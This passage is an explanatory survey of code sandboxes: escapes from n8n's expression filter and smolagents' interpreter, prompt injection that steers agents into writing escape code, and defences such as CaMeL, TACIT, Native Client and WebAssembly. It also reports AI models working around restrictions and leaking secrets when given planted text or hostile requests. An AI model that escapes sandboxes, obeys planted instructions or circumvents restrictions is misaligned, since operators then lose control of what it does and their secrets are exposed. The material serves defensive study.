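n8n's repair for the December flaw did not hold either. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that as many as ten researchers had received credit for finding further escapes, which n8n grouped as CVE-2026-25049. One of them was Fatih Çelik, who had reported the December flaw and thought the two could count as a single vulnerability, since the second only bypassed the first repair. Some of the ten may have worked together, but the number suggests that the bypass was not hard to find.

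Another was Cris Staicu of the security firm Endor Labs, who had helped build SandDriller. He blamed a misunderstanding about types. n8n's programmers write in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which they can declare that a function accepts only strings. The compiler checks this declaration against the calls in n8n's own source code and then removes it. Nothing enforces it when the program runs, so an expression could pass the sanitizer an object or an array instead, and the sanitizer would miss the forbidden name.

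Crockford had repaired the same kind of mistake in ADsafe with `string_check`, which tests each argument at run time. Endor Labs likewise recommended run-time checks for anything that comes from untrusted code. A type checker can catch this mistake only if its types describe what an attacker may supply. In the ADsafe proofs, Politz and colleagues gave every value from a guest the type Untrusted, so their type checker reported an error wherever the library used such a value as a string without testing it. n8n's source declared the value to be a string, so the compiler reported no error.

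Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover* reports that n8n patched an escape Pillar Security had found, but the patch could be bypassed 24 hours after its release.

### Names the rewriter missed

Three of the flaws came from the rewriter. It had to redirect every name that an expression used without defining, and missing one could expose the real `process`. n8n closed one such gap, CVE-2026-27577, in late February. Its bulletin listed the flaw as critical, along with a separate escape from the component that runs longer scripts.

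Security Joes, another security firm, then examined the February repair. It found a further gap on 14 July and reported it the next day, and n8n released a fix on 22 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). The gap involved arrow functions, a short notation for functions that the 2015 JavaScript standard introduced. An arrow function's body can be a single expression, without braces or a `return` statement. n8n's rewriter had a branch for arrow functions, but it did nothing, so a bare name used as the body kept its ordinary meaning.

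This gap alone did not give the researchers control of the server. They also needed a second gap, in the property checks, which examined names in the usual positions of the syntax tree but not names passed to built-in functions as arguments. Security Joes said of the two gaps that "neither was covered by tests". The Hacker News confirmed the first gap by comparing n8n's source code before and after the fix, but did not confirm the whole attack.

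The repair added a rule for the short form of arrow function. NVD's *CVE-2026-72765* lists the repair as part of versions 2.31.5 and 2.32.1. Six weeks later, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85165* (2026) recorded four more positions where the rewriter had not rewritten names, including `switch` cases and the `extends` clause of a class. An expression could use these positions to change the server's objects, and the changes lasted until someone restarted the server. n8n fixed this in version 2.36.2.

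All these gaps arose because the rewriter passed code through unchanged when it had no rule for the syntax. A missing rule, like an omission from a denylist, broke no legitimate workflow, so only an attacker had reason to look for it. Even a rewriter that refused unknown syntax could have missed the arrow function, since n8n's programmers knew about arrow functions and had decided they needed no special treatment.

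NVD's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026) describes a flaw in the n8n code that sanitizes computed property names, but does not identify the assumption that failed. It shows that this part of the filter was still unreliable in July, after the repairs in December and February.

### The filter's own tools

The last two flaws were in code that the filter depended on. After checking an expression, n8n printed a new program from the syntax tree, a precaution that Caja had also adopted. The printer called a built-in JavaScript function to put text safely inside quotation marks, but expressions shared that function with the server and could replace it. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026), by replacing the function, one expression could insert an attacker's code into programs that n8n generated later.

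Heyes had done much the same to AngularJS by altering `charAt`, which its parser used. Freezing the built-in functions before guest code runs, as Hardened JavaScript does, prevents this. So does keeping a private copy of them that guest code cannot reach.

The other flaw let an expression replace the sanitizer, `__sanitize`, because the rewritten program looked it up through `this`, which an expression could change. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) explains that n8n did not stop an expression from defining a class with a member of the same name, so the program would use that member instead of the real check. Facebook had made the same mistake with `ref` and `idx` in 2008.

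This flaw also affected n8n's editor, which runs expressions in the browser to preview their results. A hostile expression saved in a workflow could run in the browser of a colleague who opened the workflow. n8n fixed this flaw and the one in the program printer in versions 1.123.76, 2.37.7 and 2.38.2.

Within a year, the filter had failed two of Anderson's three requirements, because guest code could tamper with it and n8n did not apply it to every access. n8n's record is stronger evidence than AngularJS's, since n8n presented its filter as a security barrier and treated every escape as a vulnerability. But it covers only one product, and some of the errors, such as allowing `with`, resulted more from n8n's choices than from the method.

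### A separate engine

n8n eventually stopped relying on the filter alone. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, the server runs expressions in a V8 isolate by default from version 2.35.0, and from version 1.123.73 in the older release line. The previous engine, now called `legacy`, remains available, but n8n has deprecated it and plans to remove it. The documentation describes it as running expressions "without isolation".

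The new engine uses the isolated-vm library. An expression in an isolate has its own built-in objects and no access to Node's modules, the file system or `process`. If the rewriter misses a name, the expression can still reach only what the isolate contains. This soon made a difference because the September flaw in the program printer did not affect the isolate engine. n8n also limits each isolate to 128 megabytes of memory and five seconds per expression, so an endless loop no longer stops the server.

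Syntax checks remain as a second layer. As of May 2026, the package still rewrote names, checked properties in the syntax tree and called `__sanitize` at run time, now inside the isolate. Developers can leave out the syntax checks, but the documentation describes this as suitable only for development and testing. The filter can stop some attacks before they reach the isolate's boundary, and a gap in it no longer gives an attacker control of the server.

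The isolate brought back the problem of moving data, which had made Figma's first plugin system slow. n8n avoids copying everything by sending only each object's field names and each array's length. When an expression reads a value, the isolate requests it from the server. This saves a good deal of work because most expressions use a small part of the workflow's data, but it also means the server has to answer requests from untrusted code.

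The first known flaw in the isolate engine was a leaked host object, as in vm2 and the Realms shim. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) describes how an expression could use array element access to obtain one of the server's own built-in objects and alter its prototype. The published consequence was denial of service, meaning that an attacker could make the server unusable. This was less severe than the command execution that the old engine's flaws allowed. n8n fixed the flaw on 22 July, before it made the isolate engine the default.

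A more serious flaw emerged in August, in isolated-vm itself. One of the library's functions copies data between isolates and can take a list of memory blocks to transfer. SecurityWeek's *Critical Isolated-vm Vulnerability Leads to RCE on Host* explains that the function read this list twice but checked it only the first time. A guest could supply a list whose entries changed in between. `safeDiv` has the same error, but the copying function is written in C++, where using the wrong kind of value can corrupt memory and give the guest control of the host process.

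The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 6.2.0 and 7.0.1 by preventing guest code from running during the copy. Magazinius and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion about security policies in 2012. Endor Labs, which reported the flaw, located it in the "native glue code" that joins host and guest, not in V8's separation of isolates. It affected programs that gave a guest at least one reference to something in the host. Endor Labs described a flaw in the library, which does not establish that an n8n expression could have exploited it.

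n8n's editor has not caught up with its server. It still uses the old engine by default, although since version 2.41.0 administrators have been able to select QuickJS compiled to WebAssembly, the combination that Figma adopted in 2019. n8n strongly recommends the change. Until administrators make it, the filter is the main protection for people who preview expressions that a colleague wrote.

From version 2.43.0, n8n also has an option to evaluate simple expressions directly, without a sandbox. It does so only if every operation in an expression is on a fixed list, such as reading a field or comparing two values, and sends all other expressions to the engine. This is also a language subset, but an extremely small one, and n8n carries out the operations itself instead of checking the text and handing it to a JavaScript engine. If an operation is missing from the list, the only effect is that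 expressions using it run somewhat slower.

The option is off by default. A related setting, new in version 2.46.0, evaluates a sample of simple expressions both ways and reports any difference in the results. Caja failed in Google Docs partly because its parser and the browser interpreted a program differently. Comparing results is an easy way to look for such differences on real workloads, but it can find only those that ordinary expressions trigger.

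### Special attributes in Python

JFrog's January report covered a second flaw, CVE-2026-0863, in the part of n8n that runs Python. A strict policy there blocked imports and many of Python's built-in functions, but the researchers still recovered objects it was supposed to withhold.

Python has its own form of reflection. Nearly every value carries *special attributes*, whose names begin and end with two underscores. Programmers call them "dunder" attributes, for "double underscore":

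```python
lamp = "red"
lamp.__class__            # <class 'str'>
```

`__class__` gives the type of a value, much as `constructor` in JavaScript gives the function that made an object. Other special attributes lead from a class to the classes it inherits from, or from a function to the global variables of the file that defined it. Debuggers and testing tools need these connections, but a sandboxed guest may be able to follow them from a harmless string or function to a powerful object in a few steps, even if it cannot use that object's name.

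A Python checker therefore has to block special attributes, but a program can look up an attribute without using the usual attribute syntax, much as a JavaScript program can with computed names. For instance, a Python format string can contain an attribute's name, and Python looks up the attribute when it fills in the string. In the syntax tree that the checker reads, the name is only part of a string.

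The n8n flaw combined string formatting with exceptions and a change in Python 3.10, according to Infosecurity Magazine. n8n's policy was thus vulnerable to leaks through exceptions, which ADsafe had tried to prevent by rejecting programs that caught them, and to new language features, which had broken Caja in 2017. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2. It had already advised companies to run Python code in an external process in production rather than in "internal" mode, which ran the code as a subprocess of the main server.

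### An interpreter for a model's code

Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for building AI agents that act by writing Python. An agent asked to compare the prices of three flights writes a short program that calls a search tool three times and sorts the results. The library runs the program and passes the output to the model, which writes the next program without anyone needing to read the code in between.

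By default, smolagents runs this code in its own interpreter, written in Python. The interpreter parses the program into a syntax tree and executes it one operation at a time. It rejects any operation its developers have not defined, allows imports only from an approved list and limits the total number of operations. This design avoids two of the weaknesses in n8n's filter. Syntax that the interpreter has no rule for causes an error, and no second parser can interpret the program differently, because the same interpreter checks and executes the code.

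However, the values it works with are ordinary Python objects from the agent's process, with all their special attributes and connections to the rest of the program. The rules therefore have to cover every object that an approved module or function can return. The wrappers in ADsafe and FBJS had the same problem.

The first of two published escapes, CVE-2025-5120, exploited this. The vulnerability record from July 2025 describes an attack on version 1.14.0 that used approved modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. The developers had assumed that if a module was safe to use, everything reachable through it was safe too. Hugging Face's own documentation notes how easily this goes wrong, since Python's module for random numbers holds a reference to the module that controls the operating system. Version 1.17.0 fixed the reported flaw.

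JFrog published the second, CVE-2025-9959, in September 2025. The interpreter's check for special attributes didn't cover every way of reading an attribute, so a program could still reach some of them and leave the sandbox. AngularJS's check for `constructor` had failed in the same way when Horn obtained the forbidden function as an ordinary value.

According to JFrog's advisory, an attacker needs *prompt injection* to exploit this flaw. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. An agent that searches for flights might open a page with hidden instructions to write a particular program. The attacker has no account on the machine and never submits code. n8n could at least advise customers to restrict who edited workflows, but an agent that reads the open web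 takes in text from people nobody has approved.

The requirement makes an attack less certain, since the model may ignore the instructions or write the program incorrectly. But the escape then depends on the model's behaviour as well as on the interpreter, and an operator who trusts the model's maker has no particular reason to trust every page the model reads.

Hugging Face warned in its 2025 documentation that no local sandbox like its interpreter can be completely secure, and that a determined attacker or a model trained to be malicious might find a way out. For stronger isolation, it recommended running the code in a Docker container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine, or on a remote service built for the purpose.

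The documentation also described two options for what to isolate. An operator can send only the model's programs to the container and keep the agent outside. This is simple and keeps the agent's passwords and access keys out of reach of the generated code, but it did not support systems in which several agents work together. The operator can also put the whole agent in the container. This isolates more of the system but requires moving the passwords and keys in too, where a generated program might be able to use them without escaping the container.

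## Does it matter that the author is a capable AI model?

An advertiser who broke out of ADsafe would have had to intend it and know how to do it. An AI model that writes code (the *generator*) can produce a dangerous program without intending harm. It may make a mistake, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, or work around a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task. A filter that handles one of these cases well can fail badly in another.

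### Mistakes, planted text and workarounds

Mistakes are the easiest case. An agent that tidies a project folder might delete the wrong files or copy a password into a log, but it isn't trying to escape the sandbox. A gap in the rules matters only if ordinary code happens to exploit it, and ordinary code doesn't replace `charAt` by accident. Even a denylist that an expert could bypass may therefore prevent a good deal of damage. Its main weakness here is that many mistakes involve only permitted operations, so a program allowed to delete files can still delete the wrong ones.

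An agent whose program fails usually reads the error message and tries again, so if a filter rejects an operation, the agent may rewrite it in a form that the filter doesn't recognize. Developers similarly use a tool to reword harmless comments that SES would reject. An agent could find a gap in the filter this way without looking for one. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, 2026) expect companies to run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, and think it highly likely that simple mistakes will then lead to serious vulnerabilities.

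When an attacker plants text for the model to read, the attacker chooses the program. The filter then has to withstand code that a skilled person may have written in advance and tested on a copy of the filter. JFrog's escape from smolagents is an example. The model's skill matters less because it may only have to copy what it reads. Some of the test attacks that Odersky and colleagues used contained complete snippets for reading secret files. A well-trained model may recognize the trick and refuse, which reduces the number of attacks that reach the filter but doesn't make the remaining ones weaker.

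In the third case, the generator itself looks for a way past a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases identified so far. A filter then has to withstand anything the generator can devise, including attempts refined after each rejection. Odersky and colleagues design for this case and treat the model as potentially "a fully cooperating attacker".

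### Why capability might make filters weaker

Individual researchers and small teams found most of the flaws in the web sandboxes, often soon after they started looking. The tool built by Taly and colleagues, for example, took only minutes to find a flaw in ADsafe that people had missed for years. Some flaws probably lasted mainly because so few people were searching for them.

A capable model could remove that protection. The research papers and security advisories about these escapes are public, so a model may have learned from them in training. It can also read the source code of a filter such as n8n's or Hugging Face's, write many variants of a program and test them on its own copy of the filter. Most of n8n's flaws repeated mistakes from older sandboxes, which suggests that knowing the literature would help an attacker a lot. Planted text also becomes more dangerous, because the attacker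 can use a model to prepare it.

There is strong evidence that AI models can find and exploit flaws in software generally. Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, an effort with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft to secure important software. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the US policy institute CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

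*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, was modestly better.

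*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes agents that looked for flaws in JavaScript packages, including code injection and prototype pollution. The agents read each package's source code with simple tools for searching and running it, without the specialized analysis software that such work normally requires. They found 36 previously undocumented flaws in recently released packages.

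Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at *finding* flaws. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organizations rose steeply after its release, but so did spending on the search, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for the model. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

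These doubts are about the size of one model's lead. They do little to reassure anyone who runs a filter, because they imply that older and cheaper models were already good at this work. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) raises a more useful reservation, reporting in May that early users still had to direct such models and check their results. A generator working alone inside an agent has no such help, although it can often check for itself whether an escape worked.

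None of this research tested a syntax filter, but it seems reasonable to infer that the results apply to filters, since a filter is far smaller than an operating system and a program either gets past it or doesn't. The same evidence also counts against the alternatives. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks consists of 41 flaws in V8, the engine whose isolates n8n now relies on. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes Mythos Preview as the first model to break consistently through the sandbox protections of modern browsers and operating systems. A more capable model is a greater threat to every software barrier, and syntax filters are in a worse position mainly because people have already found so many gaps in them.

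### Defenders can use the same models

Developers can also use these models to search their own software for flaws before attackers do. According to an Anthropic page advertising its security products, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to ship 271 additional fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

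A filter's developers could do the same. The two gaps that Security Joes found in n8n had no tests. If a model had been asked to list every position in a syntax tree where a name can appear and to write a test for each, the tests would probably have exposed at least the first gap. Such testing would be most valuable before release, because a later fix helps only the people who install it. The US government listed n8n's December flaw as exploited almost three months after a fix was available. Epoch AI expects that developers and users would have to patch software much faster if models like Mythos were widely available.

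Anderson's objection to hiring experts to break into a system also applies to using models for this. A strong model's failure to find a way in is better evidence of security than a weak model's, but it isn't proof. If the same model wrote the code and tests it, it is also difficult to know whether it searched as hard during the test as it might later.

### Writing only what the rules allow

A model's capability may help defenders more by letting them require a much narrower language. The web sandboxes had to suit human programmers, who wanted to keep their old code and habits. Few of them would have put up with writing `a.slice(n, n + 1).pop()` instead of `a[n]`, as the first subset of Maffeis and colleagues required. A model would only have to write a few extra characters. A host could therefore exclude most of the features that made the earlier escapes possible.

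The operator can even stop the generator from writing anything outside that language. A language model produces text in small pieces called *tokens*. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs the model picks one. In *constrained generation*, the software first checks whether the program would still be completable with that token added. If L is the set of valid programs, an unfinished program s is acceptable when it belongs to this set:

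```text
{ s : there is some text t such that s followed by t is in L }
```

If the new token would take the program outside the set, the software sets the token's probability to zero and picks another. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it checks only finished programs.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, applied the method to types as well as grammar. Suppose a model has written this much TypeScript:

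```ts
const wind = 12;
parseInt(wind
```

`parseInt` expects a string, but `wind` is a number. Closing the bracket here would be syntactically valid but cause a type error, so the software rejects the bracket. It accepts `.toString()`, which converts the number to a string. To make such decisions, the software has to search for a sequence of operations that leads from the current type to the required one.

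Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two standard sets of programming problems. When the models wrote new code, type constraints reduced compilation errors by 75% on one set and 56% on the other. Perfect grammar constraints would have reduced them by only 9% and 5%. Generating a program took roughly 40% to 50% longer with the type constraints. The constraints covered only part of TypeScript, so the researchers applied them only to programs that had failed to compile without them.

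This experiment measured whether programs compiled and worked, not whether they were safe. A host could define L as a safe subset and enforce it the same way during generation, but this would be no more secure than checking the finished program. Both methods fail if L contains a dangerous program, or if the checker and the engine interpret the text differently. Enforcing L during generation wastes less computation on programs the host would reject, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

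Mündler and colleagues also cite evidence that models are less adaptable than the argument for narrow languages requires. Leading models of early 2025 produced code that didn't compile in 40% to 60% of attempts at difficult problems in OCaml and Haskell. Both languages are rare in training data, and a newly invented one would be even rarer.

### CaMeL's small Python

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) avoids this problem by using a restricted form of Python, which models already write well. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it divides the work between two models. One sees the user's request and writes a plan as a program, but never sees the documents or emails that the plan will handle. The other reads those documents but can't use any tools. In simplified form, a plan might look like this:

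```python
notes = get_meeting_notes()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", notes)
send_email(address, "See you tomorrow")
```

Planted text in the notes might make the second model return an attacker's address, but it can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read that text. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program one operation at a time, much as smolagents does, and also records where each value came from. Because the record shows that the address came from an untrusted document, a policy can block the email or require the user's approval before the interpreter sends it.

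The language is small enough to make this kind of tracking manageable. According to Odersky and colleagues, a CaMeL program can't define its own functions, which would severely restrict a human programmer but matters less in a short plan.

Odersky and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, TACIT, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text to divert agents from their tasks. They took CaMeL's results from its published evaluation and ran TACIT with the same two models. For each system, the benchmark counted one success in 1,926 attacks. TACIT's was a technicality, because the agent had booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another.

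The systems differed more in how many ordinary tasks they completed:

| Tasks | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 53% | 57% | 63% | 59% |
| Office work | 54% | 51% | 81% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 49% | 40% | 69% | 48% |
| Travel | 1% | 64% | 74% | 69% |

Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable, but some differences are large. With CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed almost none of the travel tasks while o4-mini completed most of them, so how much a restricted language reduces task completion can depend heavily on the model. The security results are also limited, because the attackers tried to redirect the agent, which is the second of the three cases, rather than find a fault in CaMeL's interpreter.

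The CaMeL paper says that CaMeL does not solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may start to accept them without reading. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that CaMeL trusts the user's own request and doesn't block side channels. For example, the number of times a program repeats a harmless action can reveal a secret number. The paper also argues that even restricted Python keeps too much of the original language, and proposes a smaller language without reflection, implicit coercion or control flow through exceptions.

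### Types that track permission

TACIT takes a different approach and keeps most of a large language. Its agents write Scala, whose compiler can track in a value's type which powerful objects the value can use. The compiler can thus confirm that a function has no access to the network or file system. TACIT uses this to let an agent work with secrets that it must not reveal:

```scala
val key = readClassified("key.txt")
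key.map(text => text.length)
key.map(text => { notes.write(text); text })
```

`readClassified` returns the file's contents in a wrapper, and `map` applies a function to them without taking them out. The compiler accepts the second line but rejects the third because its function uses `notes`, which can write to a file. If a program tries to print the wrapped value, the agent sees only asterisks, because the host wrote the wrapper's `toString` method.

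Odersky and colleagues point out that an ordinary sandbox would miss a leak that uses only permitted actions. If an agent may read a private file and send text to a cloud model, it can send the file's contents without breaking either rule. Google's bounty team had made a similar point about AngularJS. An isolate or a WebAssembly engine doesn't solve this problem, which is a reason to restrict the language even when the program runs in a separate engine.

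The rules still define a language subset, and some of them are familiar. The compiler's "safe mode" bans reflection and type conversions that it can't check, and limits programs to library code that someone has judged safe. It allows Java's `Class` object but blocks its reflection methods, so the allowlist contains a small denylist. Safe mode still allows programs to throw exceptions because banning them would be impractical, so TACIT catches them and turns them into ordinary values.

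The trusted part is also not small in Anderson's sense. TACIT's library is about 1,000 lines, but the host must also trust the Scala compiler and the software that runs its output. Researchers have computer-checked proofs for the type system that underlies the tracking, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs its own proof. If an agent is allowed to start other programs, the rules don't apply to those programs.

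The models coped well with the unfamiliar language. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models did slightly better writing Scala than calling tools in the usual way, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On a benchmark of real software repairs, one model did slightly worse with Scala, scoring 41.7% against 43.3%. At most 8% of the programs in the customer-service tests needed a second attempt, even though the Scala feature they used is experimental and models have few examples of it to learn from. This is better evidence for narrow languages than the results from early 2025, although Scala itself is well established.

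### One restriction, two models

Odersky and colleagues also tested the same restriction with a stronger and a weaker model, which bears directly on whether capability matters. Each model worked on a software project that contained secret keys and documents. In 120 trials, planted text tried to make the model reveal a secret during an ordinary task. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority to see them. The researchers ran every trial with and without the protective types:

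| Model | No leak, with protective types | No leak, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 |

Without the types, safety depended on the model. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in eight of the 11 trials with a hostile user, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two. With the types, neither leaked anything, which Odersky and colleagues take as evidence of a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model.

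The guarantee would come from the type system, if its rules and the compiler are correct, which 131 trials can't establish. The trials show that the rules stopped straightforward attempts, including deceptive requests and ready-made code for reading the secret files. The stronger model was safer in the unprotected trials because it was more willing to refuse, but the argument that capability weakens filters is about a model's ability to get past them. To measure that ability, researchers would have to give models of increasing strength the same filter and its source code, ask each to escape, and count how many succeed.

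## Where has checking program text worked, and what does it leave open?

Checking a program's text can make it safe to run, even though many sandboxes have been broken and a theorem from the 1950s seems to rule that out. Browsers routinely check and run strangers' code in WebAssembly, the low-level format that Figma adopted for its plugins, and researchers have proved a checker for Intel machine code correct.

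### What Rice's theorem rules out

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that always knows whether a program will send an email, and gives it this one:

```js
search();
sendEmail();
```

`search` sends no email. It looks for a number with some rare property and stops if it finds one. The program therefore sends an email only if `search` finishes, so the checker has to determine whether it will. Since `search` could be any calculation, the checker would have to be able to determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this.

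The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one whose only mistakes are rejecting safe programs. Such a checker could reject every program that contains a way to send email. If `search` never finishes, rejecting this program is a mistake, but the host loses only a harmless program. A checker can also require a run-time test where it can't predict what the code will do, as JSLint did when it made advertisers write `ADSAFE.get`.

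The JavaScript sandboxes failed because their rules had gaps and their trusted code had faults, and Rice's theorem makes neither inevitable. The theorem does mean that a checker that accepts no unsafe programs will reject some safe ones, so it is worth having only if it still accepts enough useful programs.

### Machine code in blocks of 32 bytes

Google's Native Client checked machine code, the raw instructions that a processor executes, so that web pages could run it. Machine code looks even less suitable for checking than JavaScript. In *Native Client*, Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009) assumed that a guest program could contain any code, so the host itself had to verify that the program followed the rules.

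The main difficulty was that one series of bytes can contain several programs. Instructions for x86 processors vary in length, and the processor starts reading wherever a jump lands:

```text
B8 90 90 90 90     read from the first byte: store a number
   90 90 90 90     read from the second byte: do nothing, four times
```

This example is harmless, but the bytes of a number could also encode an instruction that calls the operating system. A checker that read only from the beginning would treat those bytes as a number and miss the instruction. Caja failed when two parsers read a program differently, but here a single processor can read the same program in two ways. Greg Morrisett, a computer scientist who had worked on the problem, told The Register (2011) that checking every possible reading was "infeasible".

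Native Client instead admitted only programs for which one reading was enough. Its main rules were:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A program cannot change its own code after loading | Running code that nobody has checked |
| No instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary | An instruction hidden across a boundary |
| A jump to a fixed address must land on an instruction that the checker has found | A jump into the middle of an instruction |
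| A jump to a computed address must first round it down to a multiple of 32 | The same, for addresses known only at run time |
| No instruction may call the operating system or change the program's memory limits | Going around the sandbox |

The fourth rule deals with the same problem that `lamp[key]` posed, since the checker can't know in advance what address a program will compute. The compiler writes one instruction to round the address down and a second to jump to it. If the program computes 1,003, it jumps to 992. The checker rejects any program that has the jump without the rounding, or that could jump to a point between the two instructions.

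Yee and colleagues could then briefly prove that a program never runs an instruction the checker hasn't checked. A program can leave a checked instruction in only three ways, and each leads to another checked instruction. It can continue to the following instruction, which the checker found by reading forward. It can jump to a fixed address, which the checker has compared with its list. Or it can jump to a multiple of 32, where an instruction always begins because no instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary.

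To limit memory access, Native Client relied on the processor, which could confine a program to one *segment*, in this case 256 megabytes. The processor tested every read and write, so the checker only had to make sure that the program never changed the segment.

The rules also banned the ordinary return instruction, which reads the return address from memory. Another thread could change that address after it was checked, much as a guest's `toString` could change a string in ADsafe. Native Client programs had to return through the checked jump instead.

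Google limited what a program could reach by omitting the system calls for opening network connections and giving programs no way to name local files. A program could still use the network through JavaScript on the page, under the browser's usual restrictions. A second, outer sandbox monitored calls to the operating system in case the first one failed.

The checker had fewer than 600 statements and read about 30 megabytes of code a second. The host didn't have to trust the compiler, because the checker would reject any program in which the compiler had broken a rule. On a standard set of benchmarks, programs ran about 5% slower on average, but the padding needed to keep instructions inside their blocks made one program more than 50% larger.

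### A contest and a proof

In 2009, Google held a public contest to find security flaws in Native Client. More than 600 people took part, according to Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009). The first-place team, Mark Dowd and Ben Hawkes, reported 12 valid issues, some of them in the checker. Google's *Security Contest Archive* lists 20 issues from the five winning teams.

Google was encouraged that nobody had found a fundamental flaw in the design. Aitel (2009), a security researcher, congratulated the winners but said that Google's announcement "gives you pause". He recalled an earlier study of a system built on VMware's virtual machines, in which seven analysts found no "show-stopping flaws" in ten weeks. Anderson gave a similar caution about teams of expert attackers. The contest did show that a short checker with a sound design could still contain mistakes an attacker could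 use.

Morrisett had been one of the judges. In 2012, he, Tan and colleagues published *RockSalt*, which presented a replacement for the checker and a proof that it worked. They wrote the proof in Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The proof shows that if RockSalt accepts a program, and the host has set up the program's memory properly, the program reads and writes only its own data and never leaves its own code. The work on ADsafe had no such proof for JSLint.

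RockSalt checks code against three patterns and rejects anything that fits none of them. One matches permitted instructions that don't jump, another matches jumps to fixed addresses, and the last matches a rounding instruction followed immediately by the jump it applies to. The checker itself is about 80 lines long because most of the detail is in tables, which the researchers generated automatically from a description of the processor's instructions and proved correct.

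The processor model and the checker together took about 5,000 lines, and the proofs took another 10,000. Writing the proofs also exposed errors. The researchers failed to prove that no series of bytes stood for two different instructions, because they had copied one bit wrongly from Intel's manual. Tests with ordinary compiled programs had missed the mistake because compilers avoid that form of the instruction. An earlier system of this kind covered only seven instructions, yet other researchers found several bugs in its decoder.

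Morrisett and colleagues also list what they left unproved. They translated the finished checker into C by hand, accepting the risk of an error in fewer than 100 lines. Their version did not support floating-point arithmetic, which many real programs need, and their model of the processor left out concurrency and interrupts. They tested the C version against Google's checker on more than 2,000 small programs, and both gave the same result every time. On a program of about 200,000 lines, RockSalt took 0.24 seconds and Google's checker took 0.90.

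In 2017, Google announced that it would phase out Native Client in most of Chrome in favour of WebAssembly, which worked in more browsers.

### How WebAssembly checks a program

WebAssembly resembles machine code, but its designers could choose every instruction with the checker in mind. W3C (2025), in version 2.0 of the standard, divides the work into decoding a program (a *module*), validating it and running it. Validation is a static check of types. This function doubles a whole number:

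```text
(func (param i32) (result i32)
  local.get 0
  i32.const 2
  i32.mul)
```

`i32` is the type of 32-bit integers. Each instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack and puts its result back there. The validator doesn't need the actual numbers. It goes through the instructions in order and keeps track of the types:

| Instruction | Effect | Types on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
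| `local.get 0` | Adds the function's input | `i32`, |
| `i32.const 2` | Adds the number 2 | `i32`, `i32` |
| `i32.mul` | Replaces two integers with their product | `i32` |

The function is declared to return one `i32`, and the stack holds one at the end, so the function is valid. If the second instruction supplied a floating-point number instead, `i32.mul` would have an input of the wrong type and the validator would reject the whole module, even if nothing ever called the function. Rice's theorem makes this kind of caution necessary. According to WebAssembly's *Validation Algorithm*, the check needs only one pass over the code.

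The validator also controls where a program can go. A jump can lead only to the boundary of a block, loop or conditional that surrounds it, so a program can't land in the middle of an instruction. Return addresses are in a call stack that the program can't read or change.

The validator leaves memory addresses to a run-time check. A module's memory is one continuous array of bytes, and a program that tries to read or write beyond the end of it *traps*, meaning it stops at once and the host receives an error. The program also traps if it calls a function from a table by number and the function does not have the expected type.

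Finally, a module starts with no access to anything outside itself, which the standard calls "no ambient access". A module that needs to print a line or open a file must list the function and its type among its *imports*, and the host decides whether to supply it. This is the object-capability principle again, but the host has far fewer escape routes to block. A WebAssembly number has no prototype or `constructor`, and another script on the page can't redefine `i32.mul`.

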